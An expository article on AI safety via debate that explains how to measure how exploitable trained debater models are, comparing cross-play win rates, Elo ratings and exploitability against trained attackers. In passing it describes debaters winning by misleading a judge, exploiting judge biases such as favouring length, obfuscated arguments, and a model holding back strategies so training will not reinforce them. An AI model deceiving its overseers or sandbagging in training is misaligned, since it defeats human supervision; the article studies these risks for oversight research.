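# Cross-play win rates, Elo ratings and persuasiveness scores as measures of how exploitable AI debaters are

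## How language-model debate works and what its experiments measure

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two language models argue before a judge, either a person or a weaker model, and each is rewarded for persuading the judge. The method is part of scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems that know more, or can do more, than their supervisors. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Irving later told Quanta Magazine that the idea grew out of attempts to split hard questions into easier ones that a model could answer honestly.

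Language models were too weak to debate when the method was first proposed. Researchers now run debates with capable models and train models on the verdicts, so they need to know whether a trained debater has weaknesses that some opponent could exploit. Most experiments instead measure how often a debater beats the other available debaters, or how often the judge reaches the correct verdict.

### The debate game and the case for honesty

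In a debate, two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making brief statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner. The game is zero-sum because one debater's win is the other's loss.

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge starts to prefer it. Alice then says that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the judge prefers Alaska again. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one debater sees no statement that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. If Alice had switched to Hawaii on her second turn, she should have lost, because a debater who changes argument concedes, and Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska.

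Twice in this story, the judge is about to decide without knowing an important fact, and each time a debater supplies it. If Bob had never heard of expedited passports, Alice would have won with Alaska, and her win would have shown only that this particular opponent had no reply.

A formula makes the same point. Replace the judge with an algorithm $H$ that returns 1 when it sides with Alice. In a debate of two statements on a question $q$, Alice can force a win if

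$$\exists x\, \forall y : H(q, x, y) = 1,$$

that is, if she has some statement $x$ that prevails whatever reply $y$ Bob makes. Longer debates alternate "there is" and "for all" in the same way. Irving and colleagues show that, with optimal play and a number of turns that grows polynomially with the size of the question, a judge who can do only polynomial-time computation can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. A judge who checks a single answer without a debate reaches only the presumably much smaller class NP. The gain comes from leaving the search to the debaters: the full tree of arguments and counterarguments may be far too large to read, but one path through it, chosen by two strong opponents, is evidence about the rest. How good that evidence is depends on the opponents, because the formula covers every reply and an actual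 debate contains one.

For debates in ordinary language, the proposal rests on an empirical claim rather than a theorem, namely that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this claim holds, Irving and colleagues hope that both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only its own. To get near an equilibrium, they propose self-play, in which a model debates copies of itself and training reinforces whatever wins. Self-play had already produced superhuman programs for Go and chess.

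Having copies of one model play both sides also keeps the players evenly matched, which matters because a much stronger Alice might tell lies that Bob cannot refute. But the copies probably share blind spots as well as strengths, so Alice does not have to answer objections that the model would never raise as Bob.

### Who argues for what

Machine-learning researchers also use "debate" for a method in which several models discuss a question and then vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) distinguishes this from debate as an oversight method, in which the participants address a judge who decides.

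Many experiments assign each debater an answer to defend. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used two-option questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. One debater defended the correct option and the other defended the most tempting wrong one. This guarantees a disagreement, and the researchers know which side is right. Under the 2018 rules, by contrast, both debaters choose their answers, may choose the same one, and never have to lie. Because some answers are easier to defend than others, Khan and colleagues swapped the assignments and averaged the results before comparing two debaters.

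*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) describes open debate, in which one debater argues for the answer it would have given anyway and the other must argue for the opposite side.

In propose-and-critique debates, Alice writes a solution, Bob criticises it, and the judge decides whether it is correct, rather than choosing between two ready-made answers. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems in this format for *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*; some of their runs also gave Alice a rebuttal. Because the roles differ, a model may write solutions that withstand criticism and still be a poor critic, and a single score for debating skill can hide that difference. Elasky and colleagues also let the critic agree with the proposer, in which case both can win, so their version is not zero-sum.

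Only Alice's opening solution is used at deployment. Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain, in a blog post with the same title as the 2026 paper, that they discard Bob, the critic, and all later turns because Bob's role is to make the training reward accurate. Bob's weaknesses can still affect the deployed model. If Bob and the judge both miss an error, Alice is rewarded for it and may keep making such errors after training.

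Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues alone. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced consultancy in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their consultant defends the correct answer half the time and a wrong one the other half, while the judge asks questions. They intended consultancy as a worst-case version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method that trains a model on people's ratings of its output. If the raters cannot tell true from false, this training rewards the model for sounding right.

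Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, added a variant called double consultancy. The judge reads speeches for both answers, but neither speaker has seen the other's speech, so any gap between double consultancy and debate reflects the value of rebuttal. A lone consultant has no opponent to exploit its mistakes, so its win rate measures only how well it persuades the judge.

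### Arguing at inference time and training on the verdict

In inference-time debate, researchers use models as released, prompt each one to play a role, and have a judge give a verdict, without updating any weights. In debate training, the verdict becomes a reward used to update the debaters. Arnesen and colleagues used the judge's stated confidence in a debater's answer as that reward. In the 2026 mathematics experiment, Kenton and colleagues sampled a frozen judge eight times per debate and rewarded each side with its share of the votes, so if six votes went to Alice, she received 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. One model played both roles and learned from both.

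In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N arguments, a scorer picks the one it rates most persuasive, and only that argument enters the debate. Khan and colleagues scored candidates with a second model that, like the judge, had no access to the story. In their 2024 experiments, Kenton and colleagues had the debater model choose among four of its own drafts.

The arithmetic shows how hard this pushes. Take a pool of $N$ arguments ranked from 1 (worst) to $N$ (best), and draw $n$ of them at random, with replacement. The argument of rank $r$ comes out on top with probability

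$$\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n,$$

the chance that nothing drawn outranks it minus the chance that everything drawn ranks below it. With a pool of 50 and ten draws, the best argument emerges about 18% of the time, against 2% for a single random draw. The argument ranked 25th emerges about once in 3,000 tries.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, uses this calculation as a cheap stand-in for debate training. Its researchers sample many solutions to a problem and many critiques of each, and have a judge score every pair. They then shift the critic towards the critiques that do most damage, and the proposer towards the solutions that hold up best against them. In the limit this approaches

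$$\max_a \min_c J(a, c),$$

where $J(a, c)$ is the judge's score for solution $a$ after critique $c$. The minimum, however, covers only critiques that the model happened to write. Best-of-N picks among things a model already says, whereas training can make a rare argument common or build up one that the original model would almost never have produced. The group also warns that its method treats each question separately, and so could miss a trick that works on the judge across many questions and that training might well reinforce.

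The distinction matters because, as Kenton and colleagues noted in 2024, the theory guarantees accurate supervision only for debaters that have converged in training against the judge in question. They treat their own inference-time results as a proxy for results with such debaters.

### Winning, finding the truth, and facing a new opponent

In one of Arnesen and colleagues' debates, two copies of the same fully trained model argue over why a family in a short story is travelling together. One says they are missionaries who want to colonise new planets, and quotes a character's plans for a good-sized community with plenty of babies. The other says they hope to make money, and quotes the grandfather on his hundred million dollars. Each then accuses the other of misreading its quotation.

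When a model debates a copy of itself, its win rate averaged over both sides is always one half, however good or bad the arguments. Comparing the judge's verdicts with the dataset's answer key shows whether the judge found the truth. The transcript doesn't show whether a different opponent could have beaten the model, because either copy may have left an opening that the other, with identical training, did not know how to exploit.

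To find out who wins, Arnesen and colleagues had to set different training checkpoints against one another, an arrangement known as cross-play. They reported judge accuracy separately, from self-play. Three kinds of metric recur in this literature:

- A cross-play win rate is the share of debates against other models or checkpoints in which the judge sides with a given debater.
- An Elo rating is one number per debater, fitted so that the differences between ratings predict win rates.
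- A persuasiveness score records how often a debater obtains the judge's approval, whether or not its answer is true, and researchers usually set it beside judge accuracy.

A debater can win by misleading the judge. A judge can also score well because the debater arguing for the wrong answer lies badly. Kenton and colleagues raised this possibility about their 2024 results because they used models that developers had already trained to be honest.

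A debater's vulnerability to new opponents matters because the hope that debate will favor honesty depends on optimal play. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2023) models debate as a game in which the first player's payoff is the probability that the judge accepts a claim, and the second player's is one minus that probability. If the claim is true, a successful protocol gives the first player a strategy that guarantees at least some fixed payoff, whatever the second player does. A debater with an undiscovered weakness falls short of that standard even if it has beaten every opponent so far. Exploitability measures the shortfall as the difference between the value of the game and the debater's payoff against the opponent best suited to beat it.

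The choice of opponent matters especially under some protocols. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) contrasts two guarantees. The stronger one is that honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice against any opponent. The weaker one is that every dishonest strategy of Alice's loses to some strategy of Bob's, though Bob's winning strategy may depend on hers in complicated ways. An earlier protocol, prover-estimator debate, provides the weaker guarantee. A dishonest Alice could then win every match in a tournament because nobody had built a Bob with the strategy that beats hers.

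Even if a winning strategy exists, training may not find it, as Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) stress in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. They construct learning problems that two opposed debaters cannot solve at all, although two cooperating debaters solve them after a constant number of mistakes. Irving and colleagues also worried that debaters could lose skills they had already learned. Once both debaters are honest, they may forget how to expose a lie, so one that goes back to lying could win for a while. Its record against current opponents would look excellent during that time. Adding earlier checkpoints to the training opponents sometimes prevents such cycles.

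*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a debate-trained system is safe to use. The argument depends on training having reached an approximate equilibrium. One obstacle is that a model may avoid trying certain strategies so that training will not reinforce them. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues suggest several checks for this, including freezing Alice and continuing to train Bob against her. If her reward does not fall much, that is evidence that she was not holding back. A tournament among finished debaters does not provide this check, because it includes no Bob trained further against the frozen Alice.

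## Exploitability and the best response

Exploitability is a standard measure in game theory of play in games with hidden information, such as poker. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual definitions for a two-player zero-sum game. Here $v_i(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ is player $i$'s average payoff when the two players follow the strategies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$. A strategy may choose among several ways of playing with fixed probabilities.

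The best response to a strategy $\pi_i$ is the opposing strategy that leaves player $i$ with the least:

$$b(\pi_i) = \arg\min_{\pi_{-i}} v_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}),$$

where $-i$ stands for the other player. The value of the game is the most that a player can guarantee against an opponent who always finds the best response:

$$v_1^* = \max_{\pi_1} v_1(\pi_1, b(\pi_1)).$$

A pair of strategies that reaches this value from both sides is a Nash equilibrium. Any other strategy has a shortfall, the gap between the value and what the strategy earns against its best response:

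$$\delta_i(\pi_i) = v_i^* - v_i(\pi_i, b(\pi_i)).$$

NashConv is the sum of the players' shortfalls, and exploitability is NashConv divided by the number of players:

$$\text{NashConv}(\pi) = \delta_1(\pi_1) + \delta_2(\pi_2), \qquad \text{exploitability}(\pi) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{NashConv}(\pi).$$

Both are zero at a Nash equilibrium and positive everywhere else.

Computing the value of a game is generally as hard as solving the game, but NashConv does not require the value. In a zero-sum game $v_1^* = -v_2^*$, so the two values cancel in the sum, leaving the total that the two best responders earn. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) gets the same total by adding what each player could gain by switching to a best response while the other player keeps the same strategy. The paper uses this measure because results against fixed opponents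 can reward brittle agents that merely exploit those opponents' quirks.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how much a strategy's result against a strong opponent can differ from its result against a best response. A win scores 1, a tie ½ and a loss 0. The equilibrium strategy picks each move with probability ⅓. Against a player who always chooses rock, it wins, ties and loses equally often, for an average of ½. Always choosing rock therefore does as well against the equilibrium strategy as that strategy does against itself, but it loses every game to an opponent who always chooses paper. No opponent can beat the equilibrium strategy on average, but it doesn't exploit an opponent's mistakes because its moves don't depend on them.

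The player that always chooses paper is also weak, since it loses every game to scissors. As Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, a best response can do arbitrarily badly against anyone other than its target. The opponent that reveals a debater's weakness may therefore be a poor debater overall.

### The same quantity in debate

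Let $W(q, p)$ be the chance that debater $q$ beats debater $p$, averaged over questions and over both assignments of sides, with ties counting as half. One side's win is the other's loss, so $W(q,p) + W(p,q) = 1$, and a debater scores ½ against itself. The value of this game is ½. Nobody can guarantee more, because an opponent can always copy the strategy and take half the wins, and by symmetry some strategy, possibly a mixed one, guarantees at least that much. The exploitability of $p$ is then

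$$E(p) = \max_q W(q, p) - \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Exploitability $E(p)$ runs from 0, when no opponent beats $p$ more than half the time, to ½, when some opponent always does. If the best possible opponent would win 80% of its debates against $p$, then $E(p) = 0.3$.

Here $q$ is a complete policy for debating rather than a reply to one question. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) defines a game in which the players choose their strategies, a question is drawn at random, and the players then exchange messages. Exploitability therefore depends on how the questions are chosen. If the best an opponent can do is win every debate on 4% of the questions and half the debates on the rest, the debater's exploitability is 0.02, which looks negligible. On a test set made up only of that 4%, it would be 0.5.

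Averaging over sides can also hide how often an attacker wins when it defends the wrong answer. An attacker that wins 95% of its debates when defending the correct answer and 45% when defending the wrong one averages 70%. Another that wins 70% from either side has the same average, so the two imply the same exploitability, but the second convinces the judge of the wrong answer far more often. Because debate is meant to find the truth, evaluations should report win rates for correct and wrong answers separately.

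If the roles are unequal, there is no reason to expect a value of ½. For example, *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) reports that in a two-player version of the board game Diplomacy, France often won only about a third of games between agents of similar strength. A France player who wins 35% of the time might be playing almost perfectly. Likewise, a debater who wins 35% of the time while defending wrong answers may be doing as well as anyone could.

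For a debate between a proposer $a$ and a critic $c$, let $J(a, c)$ be the average share of the judge's votes that go to the proposer's solution, and let $v$ be the unknown value of the game to the proposer. The proposer's shortfall is $v - \min_{c'} J(a, c')$, and the critic's is $\max_{a'} J(a', c) - v$. Adding them removes $v$:

$$\text{NashConv}(a, c) = \max_{a'} J(a', c) - \min_{c'} J(a, c').$$

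Suppose Alice, the proposer, receives 0.60 of the votes against Bob, her current critic. The best possible critic would reduce her share to 0.40, and the best possible proposer would get 0.75 against Bob. NashConv is 0.35 and exploitability is 0.175. The value of the game lies between 0.40 and 0.75, so Alice's own shortfall could be anything from 0 to 0.35. If each model plays both roles and we average the results, the value returns to ½ and the formula for $E(p)$ also gives 0.175, but that figure doesn't show how much of the exploitability comes from each role.

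This matters because only the proposer's solution is used at deployment. Comparing proposers' shortfalls is easier than measuring one proposer's shortfall, because the unknown $v$ is the same for every proposer in the same game. The proposer that keeps the larger share of votes against its own best critic therefore has the smaller shortfall.

### Flaws in the judge and flaws in the debater

An opponent can win by exploiting either the judge or the other debater. A judge exploit is a tactic that works because of a flaw in the judge, and so works against many debaters. In preliminary runs where Kenton and colleagues put no word limit on critiques, the critic, Bob, wrote much longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. A critic rewarded for winning can find this tactic without studying its opponent, because longer critiques help it win no matter who wrote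 the solution.

A debater-specific weakness is a flaw in one debater's play that an opponent has to steer the debate towards. Suppose a debater defends its quotations well but withdraws a true claim whenever someone asks it to put the events of a story in order. Most opponents would never ask. If one happened to ask during self-play, the next updates might remove the weakness before the opponent learned to rely on it. An opponent trained against a frozen copy of the debater can try the question repeatedly and build its whole case around it. Similarly, Timbers and colleagues' Go attacker learned to lead its target into positions that the target misjudged.

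An opponent can exploit some flaws in a debater without this kind of steering. Early in training, the critic in Kenton and colleagues' experiment often conceded, which would have benefited any proposer and shown up in an ordinary tournament.

Running a successful attacker against other debaters can help distinguish the two kinds of exploit. If it beats its target 80% of the time and unrelated debaters 78% of the time, it has probably found a judge exploit. If it beats the others only 50% of the time, the weakness is probably specific to the target. Debaters that share a base model may also share weaknesses, so the comparison should include some with a different base model from the target's.

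Both kinds count towards $E(p)$, because the best response uses whatever wins over the judge. If the judge favours length, a concise and honest debater may be highly exploitable, while a long-winded one is hard to beat. Low exploitability means a debater is close to optimal for a particular judge, and optimal play in front of a bad judge may be dishonest.

Obfuscated arguments fall between the two categories. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a debater who breaks an easy question into subclaims so difficult that the opponent cannot find the false one, even if both sides know it exists. In their code review example, Alice submits a large change to a program, and it fails in a way neither she nor Bob can readily identify. Under earlier recursive protocols, where debaters keep breaking a claim into smaller ones, Bob loses because he cannot point to the flaw.

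An argument with a flaw that no debater can locate would beat most opponents, so a comparison with other debaters would suggest that it exploits the judge. The judge may have no bias to correct, however, because it misses the flaw only when nobody can show it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules of the debate instead. Bob assigns probabilities to Alice's subclaims, and Alice must show that one of his probabilities is wrong in a particular direction. Bob therefore wins if neither debater can locate an error. Missing a flaw is still an ordinary weakness in Bob if a somewhat better Bob could have found it with a reasonable amount of computing power.

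### Training a targeted attacker

Nobody can search every possible debating policy for the best response, so researchers approximate it by freezing one player and training another to beat it. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) explains that once the other players are fixed, their moves are part of the environment. Any method for training a single agent can then be used.

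For debate, the procedure begins by freezing the judge and the debater's weights, prompt and sampling settings. The attacker then debates this one opponent many times and is rewarded only when the judge sides with it, not for telling the truth or doing well against other debaters. If the roles differ, each needs its own attacker. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) trained a separate attacker for each seat in Liar's Poker, a bluffing game about hidden digits, and found no material difference between the seats.

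An attacker can be much smaller than its target. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) describes training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against a frozen 120-billion-parameter model, GPT-OSS-120B, in a game called Trust-and-Split. The small model's reward rose during training while the large model's fell. The game was not a debate and had no judge, but the result suggests that a language model doesn't have to be stronger than its opponent to find the opponent's weaknesses.

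After training, the attacker must debate its target on questions that were not used to train or select it. Otherwise it may have memorised what to say about particular questions. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) applies the same precaution to matching pennies, a game in which a player loses when the opponent predicts their choice. The study used half of each model's replies to pick the opponent's best action and the other half to measure the opponent's gain. Against GPT-6 Luna, the opponent gained 23.6% of its equilibrium payoff. When the model had access to a randomizer, the gain was 3.7%, with a confidence interval that included zero.

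Choosing the best of several attackers creates a similar problem. If twenty attackers each have a true win rate of exactly 50% and each plays 100 debates, the luckiest will win about 59 on average. Reporting that figure would give an exploitability of 0.09 where there was none. Running the chosen attacker again on fresh questions removes the error.

Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N search over critiques is a substitute for a trained critic that takes less compute. It can underestimate what an attacker would achieve, because it misses critiques that the model rarely writes. It can also overestimate this, because it uses the judge's scores to choose a critique separately for each solution, whereas a trained attacker has to learn a policy that works on questions it has not seen.

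In *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers*, Gemp, Patel and colleagues (2024) modelled dialogues, including debates, as games with defined strategies and payoffs, then measured how exploitable they were. Dialogue guided by game-theoretic solvers was less exploitable than unguided dialogue. Such a result covers only the strategies in the model, and a trained attacker can also come up with arguments that the researchers did not list.

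### Why a failed attack proves little

Any attacker $\hat{q}$ is one of the opponents in the maximum, so

$$E(p) \geq W(\hat{q}, p) - \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

A successful attack therefore sets a floor under exploitability, apart from sampling error. An unsuccessful one sets no ceiling.

The lower bound on exploitability can depend heavily on the attacker used. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* tested three attackers against the same frozen agent, which had already beaten top human players. They won 65.7%, 77.0% and 90.5% of the time. If the researchers had tried only the first, the agent would have seemed much less exploitable than it was. The strongest attacker started from the target's own neural networks and then learned both to judge positions and to propose moves.

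An attacker that starts as a copy of the target already understands the game well, but in debate it may also inherit the target's blind spots. This could undermine the frozen-Alice check that Buhl and colleagues suggest. If Bob is a copy of the same model as Alice, he may avoid the same strategies she does, and the check would then pass even if those strategies could beat her.

An attack can also fail because the attacker never wins in training and so has nothing to learn from. Timbers and colleagues trained an attacker against their own chess program, an implementation of AlphaZero. It learned to beat a version of the program from early in training, but not later versions. They believe that it could not find a first win against those. Yet the program couldn't beat Stockfish, a standard chess engine, above level 5, so testing it against an existing engine would have revealed more than the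 targeted attack did.

An attacker can start learning more easily in debate, because a judge can report partial confidence or split its votes, but this signal may still be poor. Kenton and colleagues froze a set of Alice's solutions and trained Bob on them in two ways. Bob learned well when he had to classify each solution as right or wrong, but slowly when he had to convince the judge of the true verdict, perhaps because the judge was hard to sway or its feedback was noisy. Evidently, Bob could learn which solutions were right and still struggle to persuade the judge. However, the experiment doesn't measure Alice's exploitability, because Bob was rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth, even when Alice was right.

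Training several attackers is better than training one. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), a study of games with very large numbers of agents, reports the highest score among three independently trained attackers, and still calls the result a lower bound. Dewey and colleagues tried a larger attacker in Liar's Poker, but it did no better. This suggests that the first attacker was not too small, though both may have used the wrong learning method.

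Testing the attacker where the exact best response is known also helps. Timbers and colleagues did this on small games, where their learned attackers recovered between 86% and 97% of the exact NashConv. No exact best response is available for debate, but researchers could plant a weakness in a debater and see whether the attacker finds it. If it doesn't, its failure to find a weakness in an ordinary debater is very weak evidence that the debater has none.

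A failed attempt to exploit an agent is much stronger evidence that the agent is hard to exploit when there is an independent explanation for the failure. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, a new attacker failed to exploit an agent trained with a method called Advantage Alignment. The agent cooperated with cooperative partners and retaliated against others, so the attacker's best response was to cooperate, which is what it learned to do.

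Even in a very small game, a null result can be consistent with substantial exploitability. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, an opponent fitted to Claude Haiku 5.5's choices gained nothing measurable once the model had access to a randomizer. The study's calculated bounds on the gain for an opponent that knew the model's exact choice probabilities ran from zero to 14.3%.

### Measuring the effort an exploit takes

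One objection to exploitability is that in some games it can fail to distinguish strong agents from weak ones. In chess, an agent that always answers the same position with the same move will lose every game to an opponent who knows one winning line against it. Its exploitability is then the same as that of an agent that resigns at once, even if it plays far better chess. Timbers and colleagues raise this problem themselves, and propose looking at how difficult the exploit was to find, for example by how much training the attacker needed.

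Exploitability is less all-or-nothing in debate, because debaters usually sample their words at random and one memorised line will not win on every question. But the maximum in $E(p)$ covers every possible text, including strange strings of words that confuse the judge. If one such string works on most questions, nearly every debater may be close to maximally exploitable, and $E(p)$ would no longer separate good debaters from bad ones.

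Limiting the attacker makes the comparison useful again. Let $Q_k$ be the set of attackers that someone can produce with budget $k$, and define

$$E_k(p) = \max_{q \in Q_k} W(q, p) - \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The highest win rate an attacker can reach against a debater can only stay level or rise as the attacker's training budget grows. Two debaters may both lose 90% of the time to an attacker with enough training, but the attacker may need a thousand practice debates to reach that rate against one and a million against the other.

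Research on games has already measured this. When Timbers and colleagues gave their Go program more search for each move, the attacker still learned to beat it, but took significantly longer. Dewey and colleagues kept the attacker's training fixed at a million steps and varied the target. The attackers earned about 1.0 unit per round against a version from very early in training and about 0.25 against versions trained for longer. Anthony and colleagues proposed "few-shot exploitability", which also limits the attacker's effort.

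For debate, researchers should report how many practice debates, judge calls and how much computing power the attacker used, along with the model it started from and its access to the target. Timbers and colleagues' attacker could consult its target's policy while choosing a move, a considerable advantage over an opponent that sees only finished statements. A better method of training attackers can make an unchanged debater look weaker, so effort figures are comparable only when the attacks used the same method and access. If the attacker never succeeds, researchers can report at most that any exploit requires more effort than they used.

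## Win rates in cross-play tournaments

Training an attacker against every debater takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually have existing debaters play one another. The resulting win rates can reveal a debater's serious weakness only if the tournament includes an opponent that exploits it and the two play each other.

### Pairings and sides

A round-robin tournament, in which every debater meets every other, takes $n(n-1)/2$ matches for $n$ debaters, or 10 matches for five debaters and 190 for twenty. Each match consists of debates on many questions, often hundreds, so the total number of debates rises quickly as debaters are added.

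A Swiss tournament needs far fewer matches than a round robin. The organisers first rank the debaters by estimated strength and pair neighbours. Each win earns a point, and after every round the organisers re-rank the debaters by points and pair each with the closest-ranked opponent it has not yet met. About $\log_2 n$ rounds are enough to rank $n$ debaters, so twenty debaters need five rounds and 50 matches.

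In either format, the debaters have to swap sides. Suppose two equally skilled debaters argue over questions on which the correct answer wins 70% of the time. If one of them always defended the correct answer, it would seem much better than the other. If they swap sides, each wins 70% of the time when defending the correct answer and 30% when defending the incorrect one, which averages to 50%.

Speaking order can distort results too. Khan and colleagues had the judge read each debate twice, the second time with the debaters' order reversed, because language-model judges often favour an argument for where it appears in the transcript. This works only if both debaters write their speeches at the same time, because reversing the order would make no sense if one were replying to the other within a round. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, found that debates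 with such replies significantly favoured the second speaker, so they alternated who opened.

### Three tournaments from 2024

Khan and colleagues ran a Swiss tournament with 20 debaters: seven versions of GPT-4-Turbo, seven of Claude 2.1, five of GPT-3.5-Turbo and one of Claude 1.3. Versions of the same model differed in how many drafts they sampled for best-of-N, and in whether another model criticised a draft before the debater rewrote it. Each debater played four matches on a set of 291 questions. Each of the 40 matches gave two win rates, one for each assignment of sides, for a total of 80. The format called for a fifth round, but the researchers stopped after four because they judged the results representative and wanted to save on computing costs.

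Those 40 matches were about a fifth of the 190 possible ones, and 25 of the 40 were between versions of the same model. The top seed, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-32, debated three other versions of GPT-4-Turbo and one of GPT-3.5-Turbo, but never Claude.

Kenton and colleagues' 2024 tournament had five debaters: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, Gemini Pro 1.5, and Gemini Pro 1.5 with best-of-4. Each wrote only an opening argument, without seeing its opponent's. Gemini Pro 1.5 judged 512 sampled pairings, spread equally over the datasets. If the sampling was even, each of the ten possible match-ups had only about fifty debates. GPT-3.5 did worse than its general abilities would suggest, and the researchers suspected that the Gemini judges preferred text from their own model family. They also cautioned that win rates give little evidence about debate as a training method.

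Arnesen and colleagues ran a round-robin among checkpoints from one training run of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They fitted Elo ratings to the results and used these to estimate how often each checkpoint would beat an average member of the pool. The starting checkpoint, which had only been trained to imitate debate transcripts, had an estimated win rate of 31%, compared with 67% for the fully trained model. In debates between the two, the fully trained model won 82.5% of the time.

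These percentages are not directly comparable with Khan and colleagues', because the two groups counted wins differently. In Arnesen and colleagues' tournament, a debater won a question if the judge's confidence in that debater, averaged over both sides, exceeded 50%. If the judge gives debater X a confidence of 80% when X defends the correct answer and 25% when X defends the wrong one, X's average is 52.5% and X wins the question. Under Khan and colleagues' method, X has one win and one loss. A small but consistent advantage can therefore produce a very high win rate under Arnesen and colleagues' method and a rate near 50% under Khan and colleagues'.

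### Tournaments since 2024

Researchers still use both formats. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, used Swiss tournaments to improve debating prompts. They began with 35 prompts in seven styles, such as rationality, authority and emotional appeal, all given to the same model. After each tournament, they discarded the lower-rated half and had a language model write variations on the rest. They repeated this for 20 generations.

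Carro and colleagues held a round-robin among four models: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models debated 145 moral dilemmas and contested questions of opinion, with three turns each. *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025) reports seven tournaments among the same four debaters, each with a different judge.

In the largest of these recent tournaments, *LivingArena* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2026), models question one another rather than debate. Ten models met in all 45 pairings, for 3,600 rounds. A questioner sees its opponent's earlier answers and can use them to choose the next question. Three other models check each question before the opponent sees it.

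Researchers can also track progress during training without a tournament. In their 2026 mathematics experiment, Kenton and colleagues measured the accuracy of the proposer's solutions, each player's reward, and how closely the judge's verdicts matched the correct answers. The rewards measure only how well the current proposer does against a critic with the same weights.

### From the average loss to the worst possible loss

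To compare a tournament result with exploitability, we have to hold the judge, the questions, the number of turns and the scoring rule fixed, because changing any of them changes the game. Let $p$ be the debater under test and $q_1, \dots, q_n$ its opponents in the pool. As before, $W(q, p)$ is the share of debates that $q$ wins against $p$, which makes it $p$'s loss rate against $q$. Then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} W(q_i, p) \;\leq\; \max_i W(q_i, p) \;\leq\; \max_q W(q, p) = \tfrac{1}{2} + E(p).$$

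A debater's average loss rate across the pool cannot exceed its worst loss rate against any single member. That worst rate cannot exceed its loss rate against a best response, because the best response is chosen from all possible debaters, including those in the pool. Neither limit depends on assumptions about language models.

Cross-play win rates may reveal little about how exploitable a debater is. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, Khan and colleagues' top seed lost 50.5%, 41.3%, 18.1% and 49.1% of its debates against its four opponents, an average of 39.8%. Given the worst of these results, its loss rate to a best response could be anything from about 50% to 100%. That range was known before the tournament, since a copy of any debater beats it half the time. The tournament also doesn't narrow the range for any other debater that no member of the pool can beat.

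A debater's average loss rate can be much lower than its loss rate against its worst match-up. If nine opponents each beat a debater 30% of the time and a tenth beats it 90% of the time, the average loss rate is only 36%. Researchers can reveal the 90% loss rate by reporting every match-up separately, but only if the tournament included the tenth opponent.

A Swiss tournament may not pair the leading debater with a specialist that beats only that debater. The specialist would lose its first matches, fall to the bottom of the ranking, and then meet other weak debaters instead of the leader. Reedi and colleagues' method would probably also delete the specialist, because it keeps only the higher-rated half of each style. A round-robin would pair the two, but it requires more matches and still includes only debaters that someone has already built.

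### Why no one in the pool may find the exploit

Versions of the same base model are likely to use the same tactics and have the same gaps in their tactics. This applies to Reedi and colleagues' pool and to most of the matches in Khan and colleagues' study.

Shared training narrows the pool further. To build their training data, Arnesen and colleagues had the model debate itself and write two versions of a speech, then used the judge's confidence to estimate which was better. They did this for 1,252 questions in each of two rounds. The checkpoints in their tournament all started from the same model and learned from the same combined data. If no sampled speech used a particular line of attack, the judge could not reward it, and every checkpoint probably lacked it.

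Nobody trained the debaters in these pools to beat one particular opponent. Khan and colleagues' best-of-N procedure shows how much ordinary optimisation can differ from a targeted attack. It scored each draft alongside a dummy reply in which the opponent merely asserted that its own answer was the best choice, so it selected the draft that did best against an opponent with no argument. The draft could still respond to the real opponent's earlier speeches, but the scoring did not test how that opponent would answer.

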